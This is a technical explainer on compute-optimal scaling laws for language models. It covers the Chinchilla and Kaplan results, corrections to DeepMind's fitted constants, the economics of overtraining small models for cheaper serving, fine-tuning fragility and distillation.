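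1. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time. Then, at 1,500 levels of compute, they looked up which run had the lowest loss. The best size grew as C^0.50.
2. They fixed nine budgets, from 6e18 to 3e21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each one. Plotted against size, the losses for one budget form a valley, and they fitted a parabola to find the bottom. The best size grew as C^0.49.
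3. They fitted a single formula for the loss to all the runs and calculated the best split from it. The best size grew as C^0.46.

All three results mean that parameters and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should make both about three times as large.

As a first check, Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with 1e21 FLOP each. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size that Kaplan's law recommends, and the other had 2.80 billion. The smaller model reached a lower loss.

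DeepMind's main test was much larger. For Gopher's compute budget, the three methods gave a best model size of 40 billion to 70 billion parameters, so DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on nearly every evaluation task.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
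| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, with 64 examples) | 28.2% | 35.5% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four. Once trained, it also uses a quarter as much compute as Gopher to process each token.

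The comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher was not perfectly controlled. By 6ND, Chinchilla took 5.9e23 FLOP and Gopher 5.0e23, although DeepMind treated the two budgets as equal. DeepMind had also switched to a better optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters) and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, these two changes alone clearly lowered the loss, so some of Chinchilla's lead probably comes from better training methods. But the small test at 1e21 FLOP and most later work also support training a smaller model on more data.

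### Deriving the best split

The third method is the most useful for planning because it gives an explicit formula for the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never perfectly predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to the results of real training runs.

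Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, outline how to get from this formula to the best split. In full, the steps are:

1. Replace D with C/(6N), so that the loss depends only on N: L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β
2. Take the derivative with respect to N and set it to zero: −αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0
3. Multiply by N and put D back in: αA/N^α = βB/D^β
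4. Solve for N, then for D:

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The equation in step 3 balances the effects of model size and data on the loss. If an engineer makes the model 1% larger, the size penalty falls by about α percent. To stay within the budget, the engineer has to use 1% less data, which raises the data penalty by about β percent. At the best split, the fall in the size penalty equals the rise in the data penalty. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), any loss formula of this kind has exactly one best split.

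Step 4 also shows that whether model size or data should grow faster depends on α and β. If they are equal, both exponents are one half and the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same at every budget. If β is smaller than α, adding data reduces its penalty more slowly than adding parameters reduces theirs, so the best plan increases data faster than model size as the budget grows.

### Errors in the published constants

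Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With a budget of 5.8e23 FLOP, close to Chinchilla's, those constants give a model of 32 billion parameters trained on 3.0 trillion tokens. That is 93 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla and just over 20 from the first two methods.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, worked out why. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered it from a chart in DeepMind's paper, where each dot's position gave a model's size and training compute and its colour gave the loss. This produced 245 runs, of which they set aside five outliers with very little training data for their model size. The published formula fitted the remaining 240 badly, for two reasons.

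One problem was rounding. The comments in the paper's source file give β as 0.2849, and rounding it to 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. With the unrounded constants, the best ratio at Chinchilla's budget is 59. The other problem was that DeepMind's fitting software stopped before reaching the best values. The team had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers small enough to trigger the software's stopping rule too early. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this.

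Early stopping also explains why the original paper gave a strangely narrow range for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

Their own fit is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The exponents α and β are nearly equal here, so the best model size grows as C^0.51. At 5.8e23 FLOP, the formula gives 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to Chinchilla's design. The third method contained an arithmetic error, and correcting it brings all three methods into agreement.

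Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper differ by up to 15% from those implied by the model designs listed beside them. They refitted the law with three different versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time. They then distorted the counts on purpose. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the ratio but kept it constant across compute budgets, while adding a fixed amount to every count made the ratio drift as budgets grew. These results are reassuring about DeepMind's experiments, but they reuse the same training runs, so they cannot show that 20 is right for other models.

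### The rule of 20 tokens per parameter

Engineers usually simplify all this to D = 20N. Substituting that into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², so

N = √(C/120) and D = 20N

For 5.8e23 FLOP, N is the square root of 4.8e21, or about 70 billion parameters, and D is 1.4 trillion tokens. For 9.4e26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, N is 2.8 trillion parameters and D is 56 trillion tokens. OpenAI's actual split may be very different.

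The table compares the rule with the other formulas. The figures for Kaplan's law include its authors' correction for batch size.

| Formula | Best split at 5.8e23 FLOP | Tokens per parameter | Best split at 9.4e26 FLOP | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 490 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 0.4 | 107 trillion parameters, 1.5 trillion tokens | 0.01 |
| Hoffmann's third method, as printed | 32 billion, 3.0 trillion | 93 | 0.9 trillion, 172 trillion | 190 |
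| Hoffmann's third method, unrounded | 40 billion, 2.4 trillion | 59 | 1.2 trillion, 133 trillion | 112 |
| Besiroglu's refit | 73 billion, 1.3 trillion | 18 | 3.2 trillion, 49 trillion | 15 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 20 | 2.8 trillion, 56 trillion | 20 |

The formulas disagree much more at the larger budget because small differences in their exponents matter more as compute grows. That budget, 9.4e26 FLOP, is about 300,000 times the largest one in DeepMind's second method, 3e21 FLOP. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.018 for their model-size exponent, enough over that range to change the best model size by about 26% and the best ratio of tokens to parameters by a factor of 1.6. They conclude that for budgets above 1e26 FLOP, the evidence is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

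Missing the best ratio wastes less compute than that range suggests, because loss rises slowly near the optimum. Under the refitted formula, a developer whose ratio is twice or half the ideal needs about 4% more compute to reach the same loss, and one whose ratio is four times too high or too low needs nearly a fifth more. These percentages are the same at every budget. A rough rule is adequate for most planning, but 4% of a $500 million run is $20 million, so developers have good reason to measure the ratio carefully.

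Gopher's split between model size and data was far outside the range where loss stays near its minimum. The model was trained on about one token per parameter, roughly a seventeenth of the optimal ratio, and the same formula implies that a run with a good split could have matched its loss with half the compute.

### How fast the need for data grows

Under the 20-to-1 rule, parameters and tokens both grow with the square root of compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the best amount of data grows by √5, or about 2.2-fold a year, and doubles roughly every ten months. Under Kaplan's law, it would grow only about 1.5-fold a year. Over five years, data would grow 56-fold under the 20-to-1 rule and 9-fold under Kaplan's law.

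Hoffmann and colleagues saw in 2022 that this would make large datasets much more important. They estimated that a compute-optimal model of GPT-3's size would need around 4 trillion tokens, whereas OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on 300 billion. A model with a trillion parameters would need 21 trillion by their projection. If the compute used in the largest runs triples each year from GPT-6 Astra's level and reaches 1.1e29 FLOP by the end of 2030, the rule implies about 600 trillion tokens for a run of that size. Developers who run short of text can repeat it or generate more, but the amount they need will keep growing as long as compute budgets do.

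### Why the two scaling laws disagreed

DeepMind suspected that the cause was the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it gradually during training, but OpenAI had used one long schedule for every model, so its shorter runs ended while the learning rate was still high. DeepMind argued that this made the short runs look worse than they should have.

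Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and found that it accounts for very little. They recreated OpenAI's setup with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then changed one thing at a time over more than 900 training runs. The table shows the exponent for the best model size after each change, for models trained on RefinedWeb, a dataset of web pages.

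| Setup | Best size grows as |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's setup | C^0.84 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | C^0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | C^0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | C^0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with a constant learning rate | C^0.50 |

OpenAI's own exponent was 0.88 before it corrected for batch size, and 0.73 afterwards.

The last layer of a language model turns its internal numbers into a score for every possible token. OpenAI left this layer out when it counted parameters and compute, which made the count about 10% too low for the largest models in the experiment and about 90% too low for the smallest. Because the small models were undercounted most, the best model size appeared to rise more steeply with compute than it actually does.

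During the warm-up at the start of training, the learning rate rises from zero. OpenAI used a warm-up of 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for models of every size. The best training length for a small model could be shorter than that, so finishing the warm-up could mean training the model on more text than it should have needed.

The batch size caused a similar problem. OpenAI usually used batches of half a million tokens, which at small budgets left the best models with only a few hundred updates, probably too few. When Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size, learning rate and another optimiser setting separately for each model size, they got almost exactly DeepMind's exponent. At Chinchilla's budget, their law predicted a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's. They got these results without lowering the learning rate during training, which rules out DeepMind's explanation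 as the main one.

Pearce and Song offered a simpler explanation, that OpenAI's result came largely from leaving out the embedding parameters when counting the size of small models. They started from DeepMind's formula for the loss and simulated what OpenAI would have measured if that formula were true, using OpenAI's model sizes and its way of counting parameters. The best model size appeared to grow as C^0.74 or C^0.78, depending on whose constants they used, which is close to OpenAI's C^0.73. They also trained five tiny models, the largest with 4.6 million parameters. These runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

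Both papers find that the method of counting mattered and that the learning-rate schedule did not. Only Porian and colleagues discuss the warm-up. Their evidence is stronger because they trained at about OpenAI's scale and reproduced both the uncorrected and the corrected exponents. They tuned their optimiser settings on runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which could bias their results towards that ratio, but they checked for this and expected any effect to be small.

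These errors all shrink as models grow. The last layer becomes a negligible part of the total, and a fixed-length warm-up becomes a small part of a long run. Most of OpenAI's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's had more than 500 million. The pattern OpenAI measured in its small models was real, but much of it came from the experimental setup and would not have continued at larger scales.

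### What changes the best ratio

Later work mostly confirms that model size and data should grow together, but estimates of the ratio between them vary. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) helps explain why. Its analysis of DeepMind's runs and a newer collection called Farseer finds that the best model size grows as C^0.5 in both. It argues that α and β both equal one third, which makes the ratio in the balance equation (B/A)³. A new architecture or dataset that changes B/A by 10% would then change the best ratio by about a third while leaving the exponent the same.

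**Architecture.** Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted a law to more than 280 runs of ordinary and mixture-of-experts models. They found that adding experts makes it better to use fewer active parameters (the ones each token passes through) and more text. Dividing the token counts they recommend by the active parameters gives these ratios:

| Budget | No experts | 8 experts | 32 experts |
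|---|---|---|---|
| 1e20 FLOP | 5.7 | 17 | 37 |
| 1e21 FLOP | 5.1 | 12 | 20 |
| 1e22 FLOP | 4.7 | 8 | 11 |

Even their ordinary models, with no experts, have a best ratio of about 5 instead of 20, so their results are more useful for comparing designs than for choosing a ratio. The effect of the experts also shrinks as the budget rises. If the law held far beyond the experiments, the difference would disappear near 1e24 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute of the largest current runs. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) argues instead that adding experts mainly changes the constants and leaves the exponents unchanged, so the difference would persist at any scale. Both papers recommend increasing data and active parameters together.

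A group at Tencent reports in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) that the best share of active parameters in mixture-of-experts models falls as total size grows. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) finds that models with more total parameters and fewer active ones reach a lower loss at every budget tested. An engineer planning such a model should count only active parameters in the 20-to-1 rule, as in 6ND, and probably needs more tokens per active parameter than for an ordinary model.

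Better data may favour larger models trained on fewer tokens per parameter, but the evidence is mixed. Researchers at DeepSeek reported this effect, which is plausible because a model may need fewer tokens if each one teaches it more. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) later found a best ratio of 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on carefully filtered web pages. But the ratio was similar whichever method the researchers used to select the text, which would be surprising if quality had a strong effect. Porian and colleagues repeated DeepSeek's analysis on one of the datasets DeepSeek had used and got an exponent close to DeepMind's. They suspect that DeepSeek had run out of fresh text and trained on some of it more than once.

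Tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, differ in how much text they put in each token. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) finds that the best number of tokens per parameter depends on the tokeniser, while the best number of bytes per parameter stays nearly constant. Suppose that 20 tokens per parameter is right for a tokeniser that averages 4 bytes per token. That is 80 bytes per parameter, so the equivalent ratio for a tokeniser that averages 5 bytes per token is 16 tokens per parameter. Differences between tokenisers may explain some of the disagreement between published ratios.

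Training at low precision, which uses fewer bits per number, is faster but makes the model learn less accurately. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) advises developers who train this way to add parameters before data, because low precision reduces the model's effective parameter count. In the experiments behind *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025), adding data beyond a certain point at low precision made models worse.

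The newest results suggest that engineers can largely choose precision separately. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026), which compares modern 4-bit and 8-bit formats, finds that the best precision rises with the budget, but the best model size and ratio barely change with precision. The 2024 paper had concluded that the best precision is generally the same at every budget.

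**Scale.** The best ratio may also drift as budgets grow, and the answer depends on the formula that researchers fit. DeepMind's formula adds separate penalties for size and data, which implies that extra text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this is not quite true. In their analysis, increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the two separate improvements would suggest. They therefore raise the sum of the penalties to a power, k:

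L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is DeepMind's formula. The power does not change where the sum is smallest, so the equations for the best split are the same as before. But fitting the new formula to the same runs gives different constants, and at the scale of frontier models the two formulas predict ratios that differ by a factor of 100.

Videau and colleagues report that their formula follows the measured ratios more closely. It is also clearly better at predicting the loss of models with unusually high or low ratios. The evidence is weaker for models much larger than those used to fit it. On the team's own runs, the average error for such models fell from 5.2% to 0.7%, but the test included only three runs. On the Farseer runs, it fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%.

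The best ratio of tokens to parameters can also behave differently outside ordinary text. *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) finds that, for models trained on written descriptions of molecules, this ratio falls steadily as compute grows. Those experiments used only 1e15 to 1e18 FLOP, and OpenAI's early experiments showed the same pattern in small models, so the molecular result is worth checking at a larger scale before anyone plans a big run around it.

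### How developers choose the split now

The 20-to-1 rule remains the usual reference point and is a sensible default for a developer with no measurements of its own. A developer planning an expensive run has good reason to measure the ratio for its own architecture, tokeniser and data. The standard procedure, which is close to DeepMind's second method, is to train models of several sizes at each of several small budgets, find the best size at each budget, and extend the line through those points to the full budget. Porian and colleagues add that the batch size and learning rate should be tuned for each model size, because otherwise the small models will be worse than they should be and the line will have the wrong slope.

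These experiments use little compute compared with the run they inform. Each of Porian's simpler experiments used about 1.5e20 FLOP in total, roughly a six-millionth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. A developer planning a frontier run would want to test much larger models than that, since the main risk is extrapolating too far. To save compute on larger studies, Videau and colleagues suggest training small models on many different amounts of text, and models of many sizes on a small amount of text, but skipping the compute-intensive combinations of large models and large datasets. This reduced the compute for one study from 5.0e22 to 5.1e21 FLOP, and their formula still gave accurate predictions.

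According to Videau and colleagues, frontier developers typically choose one ratio between model size and data and keep it as they scale up. The developers then fit a simple curve of loss against compute at that ratio and use it to predict the full run's loss. Videau and colleagues' example is a 2024 DeepSeek paper, so it is unclear how many of the leading companies do the same. The method predicts the planned model's loss well, but it does not show whether a different ratio would have been better.

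Developers often train on well over 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-to-1 rule minimizes training loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model. A developer that expects heavy use can therefore save money by training a smaller model on much more text.

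## Why are models trained on more data than the compute-optimal rule advises?

The 20-to-1 rule leaves out the compute needed to run the finished model, which is about two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. A model with half the parameters takes half the compute to run, and with enough extra training text it can often match the larger one. Engineers call any training run well past the compute-optimal ratio "overtraining", whether or not the extra text does any harm.

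### The cost over a model's lifetime

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add the two costs together. If S is the number of tokens the model will process for users over its lifetime, then

lifetime compute = 6ND + 2NS

Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana and colleagues fix the loss and look for the N and D that reach it with the least lifetime compute. They have to find the answer numerically, but the condition it satisfies is simple. With the loss formula from the previous section, it is

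αA/N^α = (1 + S/(3D)) × βB/D^β

If S is zero, this is the earlier balance equation for training alone. As S grows, the best plan has a larger size penalty and a smaller data penalty, which means training a smaller model on more text. Serving three tokens takes as much compute as training on one, so the plan hardly changes until S is a sizeable fraction of D.

Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, makes a convenient example. Using the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, a developer could halve its size as follows:

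1. Chinchilla's size penalty is 0.0815 and its data penalty is 0.0752.
2. Halving N multiplies the size penalty by 2^0.3478, which raises it by 0.0222 to 0.1037.
3. To keep the same loss, the data penalty has to fall by 0.0222 to 0.0530. That takes (0.0752/0.0530)^(1/0.3658), or about 2.6 times as many tokens.
4. Half the parameters and 2.6 times the tokens make 1.3 times the training compute, an extra 1.8e23 FLOP.
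5. Each served token then takes 7e10 fewer operations, so the smaller model repays the extra training after about 2.5 trillion served tokens.

A service handling 7 billion tokens a day would reach that point in a year. The table extends the calculation to a model a quarter of Chinchilla's size. All three models have the same predicted loss.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Lifetime compute, 1 trillion served | 10 trillion served | 100 trillion served |
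|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9e23 | 7.3e23 | 2.0e24 | 1.5e25 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 7.7e23 | 8.4e23 | 1.5e24 | 7.8e24 |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,700 | 3.1e24 | 3.1e24 | 3.4e24 | 6.6e24 |

Halving Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters without losing performance takes relatively little extra training compute, but halving them again takes much more. Counting both training and serving, the 17.5-billion-parameter model uses less total compute than the 35-billion one only after serving about 66 trillion tokens. Under the formula, a model below roughly 11 billion parameters could not match Chinchilla with any amount of text, because its size penalty alone would exceed both of Chinchilla's penalties combined.

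Sardana and colleagues calculate that a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model, and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens, can save 17% of lifetime compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion served tokens, the best option is to train a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data, which saves 28%. These percentages rely on DeepMind's published constants, so they are affected by the errors that Besiroglu and colleagues later found.

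This comparison assumes that the developer can forecast demand before training starts, but *Foundations of the Scaling Law* points out that it also works with an uncertain forecast. The saving rises linearly with the number of tokens served, so the expected saving depends only on average demand. Suppose a developer sees an 80% chance of serving 1 trillion tokens and a 20% chance of serving 20 trillion. The average is 4.8 trillion, well above the break-even point, so the half-size Chinchilla is the better choice even though it has an 80% chance of wasting compute.

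### Operations are not money

Counting operations understates the case for small models, because an operation usually takes more hardware time when a model is writing an answer than when it is training. To write each new token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and it spends much of its time waiting for them. Sardana and colleagues assume 50% utilisation for training and for reading users' prompts, but only 1% for writing. Dividing operations by utilisation gives 12N for a training token and 200N for a written one, where N is the number of parameters. A written token therefore occupies the hardware for as long as about 17 training tokens, even though it takes only a third as many operations as one training token.

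Comparing models by money instead of operations can change which one is the better choice. For 2 trillion served tokens, "Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" calculates that a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model takes only 1.3% more operations than the best alternative of equal quality, but costs 36% more. With the paper's utilisation figures and its typical request of 70 tokens in and 215 out, the half-size Chinchilla would make up for its extra training after about 67 billion served tokens instead of 2.5 trillion, if chip prices were the same for training and serving.

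One per cent utilisation is pessimistic, because a busy service can process many users' requests together and share each fetch from memory among them. If utilisation for writing were 10%, the break-even point would be about 630 billion tokens, still only a quarter of the figure from operations alone. A developer with steady demand therefore has good reason to overtrain.

### Do small models keep improving?

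These savings depend on a formula that DeepMind fitted mostly to runs with fewer than 100 tokens per parameter. To test the formula at higher ratios, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, without repeating any text. They trained the smallest model on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and some of the larger ones on up to 1,000. Loss kept falling in every case, and so did the error rate on a broad set of benchmarks.

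They read this continued improvement as evidence against a "critical model size", below which a model could never match a compute-optimal one. But the improvement is compatible with such a minimum, because in DeepMind's formula a small model's loss can keep falling forever without getting below E + A/N^α. The experiments do rule out an early plateau.

When fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, the formula overestimated how much more text would help at extreme ratios. The half-size Chinchilla is close to the edge of this range, so its numbers are reasonable. The quarter-size model is far outside that range and would probably need even more than 29 trillion tokens.

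### What developers do

The table gives the ratios for some well-documented models. The older Llama figures come from Sardana and colleagues, and the Gemma figures come from *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026). *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) lists the sizes and token counts for OLMo 2, SmolLM3 and Apertus. For the two mixture-of-experts models, the ratio uses active parameters, with the ratio for total parameters in brackets.

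| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| LLaMA 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 140 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 |
| Gemma 7B | 2024 | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 860 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
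| Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | 9 billion | 8 trillion | 890 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 billion active, 671 billion total | 14.8 trillion | 400 (22) |
| OLMo 2 32B | 2025 | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 190 |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 3,700 |
| Apertus 8B | 2025 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 13 billion active, 400 billion total | 17 trillion | 1,300 (43) |

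The models with very high ratios of training tokens to parameters are small. Meta trained both the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, so the smaller model's ratio is almost fifty times the larger one's. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the 405-billion-parameter model as roughly compute-optimal by Meta's own scaling laws, although its ratio is nearly twice the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Meta deliberately trained its smaller models for much longer than is compute-optimal, and reports that they perform better than compute-optimal models that take the same compute to run.

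Llama 3 8B took 7.2e23 FLOP to train by the 6ND estimate, more than Chinchilla, though it is about a ninth the size. Under Besiroglu's constants, Meta could have reached the same loss with a fifth of that compute by training about 34 billion parameters on 640 billion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model uses less compute per token served, which would make up for the extra training compute after roughly 11 trillion tokens. This is only a rough guide, since the constants come from different data and much lower ratios of tokens to parameters. It also doesn't account for the fact that Meta paid for the training, while much of the saving goes to people who download the model and run it on their own hardware.

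Mixture-of-experts models get some of the same benefit because only their active parameters add operations. The operator still needs enough memory for all the parameters, though.

### Models that answer many times

Some services have a model attempt the same question many times and keep the best answer, which further increases the compute needed to run it. Roberts and colleagues work out the best model given one compute budget for training and another for answering each question. With N parameters and k attempts, answering takes 2Nk operations per token, so a model a tenth the size can make ten times as many attempts on the same budget.

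One study fitted scaling laws to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters and found that the best plan moved far into overtraining. In one test, every model was trained with 2.56e19 FLOP. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model found the right word in at least one of its 27 attempts 49.9% of the time. The best compute-optimal model, which had 455 million parameters and about two attempts, scored 27.3%. By the 6ND estimate of training compute, the smaller model had trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter.

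This measure counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so it suits tasks where software can check the answers, such as mathematics or programming, better than tasks where someone has to pick the right one. The models were also tiny, and on some of the tests even the best models were right less than 2% of the time.

### Can a model train for too long?

Developers nearly always fine-tune a model after pretraining, for example to make it follow instructions. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer pretraining can make the fine-tuned model worse. They took copies of three open models saved at different points in pretraining, fine-tuned each copy on the same data, and chose the best learning rate for each one.

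The clearest result came from OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, it kept improving up to 3 trillion training tokens. After fine-tuning on instructions, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 3% lower than the version trained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it did no better than a version trained on half as much text.

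Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the decline appeared beyond 2.5 trillion tokens, or about 2,500 per parameter. If the decline depends on this ratio, the larger model would not show it until about 17.5 trillion tokens.

Their explanation is that long pretraining makes parameters more fragile. They trained models of 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained longer. At first, the gains from more text outweighed this fragility, but eventually the damage grew faster than the gains. Fine-tuning had a similar effect. A lower learning rate during fine-tuning reduced the damage but sometimes left the model worse at its new task.

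Later work puts much of the blame on the learning rate during pretraining. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, measured sharpness, which is how strongly a model reacts to small changes in its parameters. For a small change, the rise in loss is roughly

½ × (distance moved)² × curvature

so the same fine-tuning does more damage where the loss curves steeply. SmolLM3's developers kept its learning rate constant for most of the run and lowered it only at the end. Sharpness stayed flat during the long constant phase and jumped when the learning rate fell. The amount the model forgot during fine-tuning jumped at the same time. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is partly correlational.

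Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found the same pattern in quantisation, which means storing a finished model's parameters with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. The quantisation error in SmolLM3 was nearly constant over trillions of training tokens and rose sharply only when the learning rate fell. Earlier studies had concluded that more training data makes quantisation more harmful, which would undercut the reason for overtraining. In a controlled test, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model and lowered the learning rate at different points between 12 billion and 100 billion tokens, and the quantisation error ended up about the same each time.

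The learning rate may not explain all of the fragility, because in Springer's small experiments longer runs were more fragile even though every run ended with a learning rate of zero. Those runs lowered the rate gradually throughout, so longer runs also spent more updates at low rates. That could reconcile the two results, but nobody has separated the effects of longer training and the learning rate in a large model.

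Several remedies have worked at small scale:

- **Keep the learning rate constant.** Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens without lowering the rate. Its pretraining loss was worse, but after fine-tuning it scored 0.7 points higher on average than the best model with a falling rate. They compared schedules at the same length, so this doesn't show whether a shorter run would have been better still.
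- **Train for flatness.** Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, used an optimiser that looks for parameters whose neighbours also have low loss. It roughly doubles the cost of each update, so they applied it only to a final 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, which had already seen 4 trillion. The model lost 31% less of its general ability after fine-tuning on mathematics, and 40% less after 4-bit quantisation.
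- **Change the data gradually.** *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reproduces the decline in OLMo-1B and finds that a smoother switch to the fine-tuning data, or mixing in some of the old data, reduces it.

The harm therefore looks real but manageable. In the tests by Roberts and colleagues, fine-tuning only slightly reduced the advantage of overtrained models. A developer of a small model should compare saved copies after fine-tuning rather than assume the last one is best.

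### Distillation as an alternative

Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger parent model, is another way to get a model that is cheap to run. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba used it for six of its smaller models. Each small model first trained on answers a parent had written. It then wrote its own answers and learned to match the parent's probabilities for each next token more closely. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says this approach greatly reduced the cost of Alibaba's small vision-and-language models, but gives no figure.

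Distillation takes more compute per token than ordinary training. If the small model has N parameters, and its parent has M parameters and processes every training token once, the total is 6N + 2M operations per token instead of 6N. For an 8-billion-parameter model with a 32-billion-parameter parent, that is 112 billion operations instead of 48 billion. Distillation then saves compute only if the small model needs less than 43% as many tokens as it would in ordinary training. A developer can reduce the compute per small model by storing the parent's output and using it to train several of them.

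The parent model does not have to be very large. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports experiments in which distillation during pretraining worked even when the parent was weaker than the model being trained. When all the models trained on 300 billion tokens, a 3.8-billion-parameter parent led to better benchmark scores than an 8-billion-parameter parent, with less than half the computation per token. The researchers made that comparison in only one training setting, which they chose because improvement was easiest there.

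Training the parent takes much more compute. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8e25 FLOP, over fifty times as much as Llama 3 8B, so training such a model only to save compute on a small one would make no sense. Meta wanted the large model anyway, and used it to improve the smaller ones after pretraining. A developer that already plans to train the parent for other reasons doesn't need to count that compute toward the small model, and can combine distillation with a long pretraining run.

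## Which data should a given budget be spent on, and what if there is too little?

A scaling law gives the number of tokens to train on but doesn't specify which text to use, and that choice depends on the compute budget. A developer with little compute can take all its tokens from its best text. As the budget grows, that text runs out, and the developer has to repeat it, add weaker text or generate new text.

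### Strict filters for small budgets

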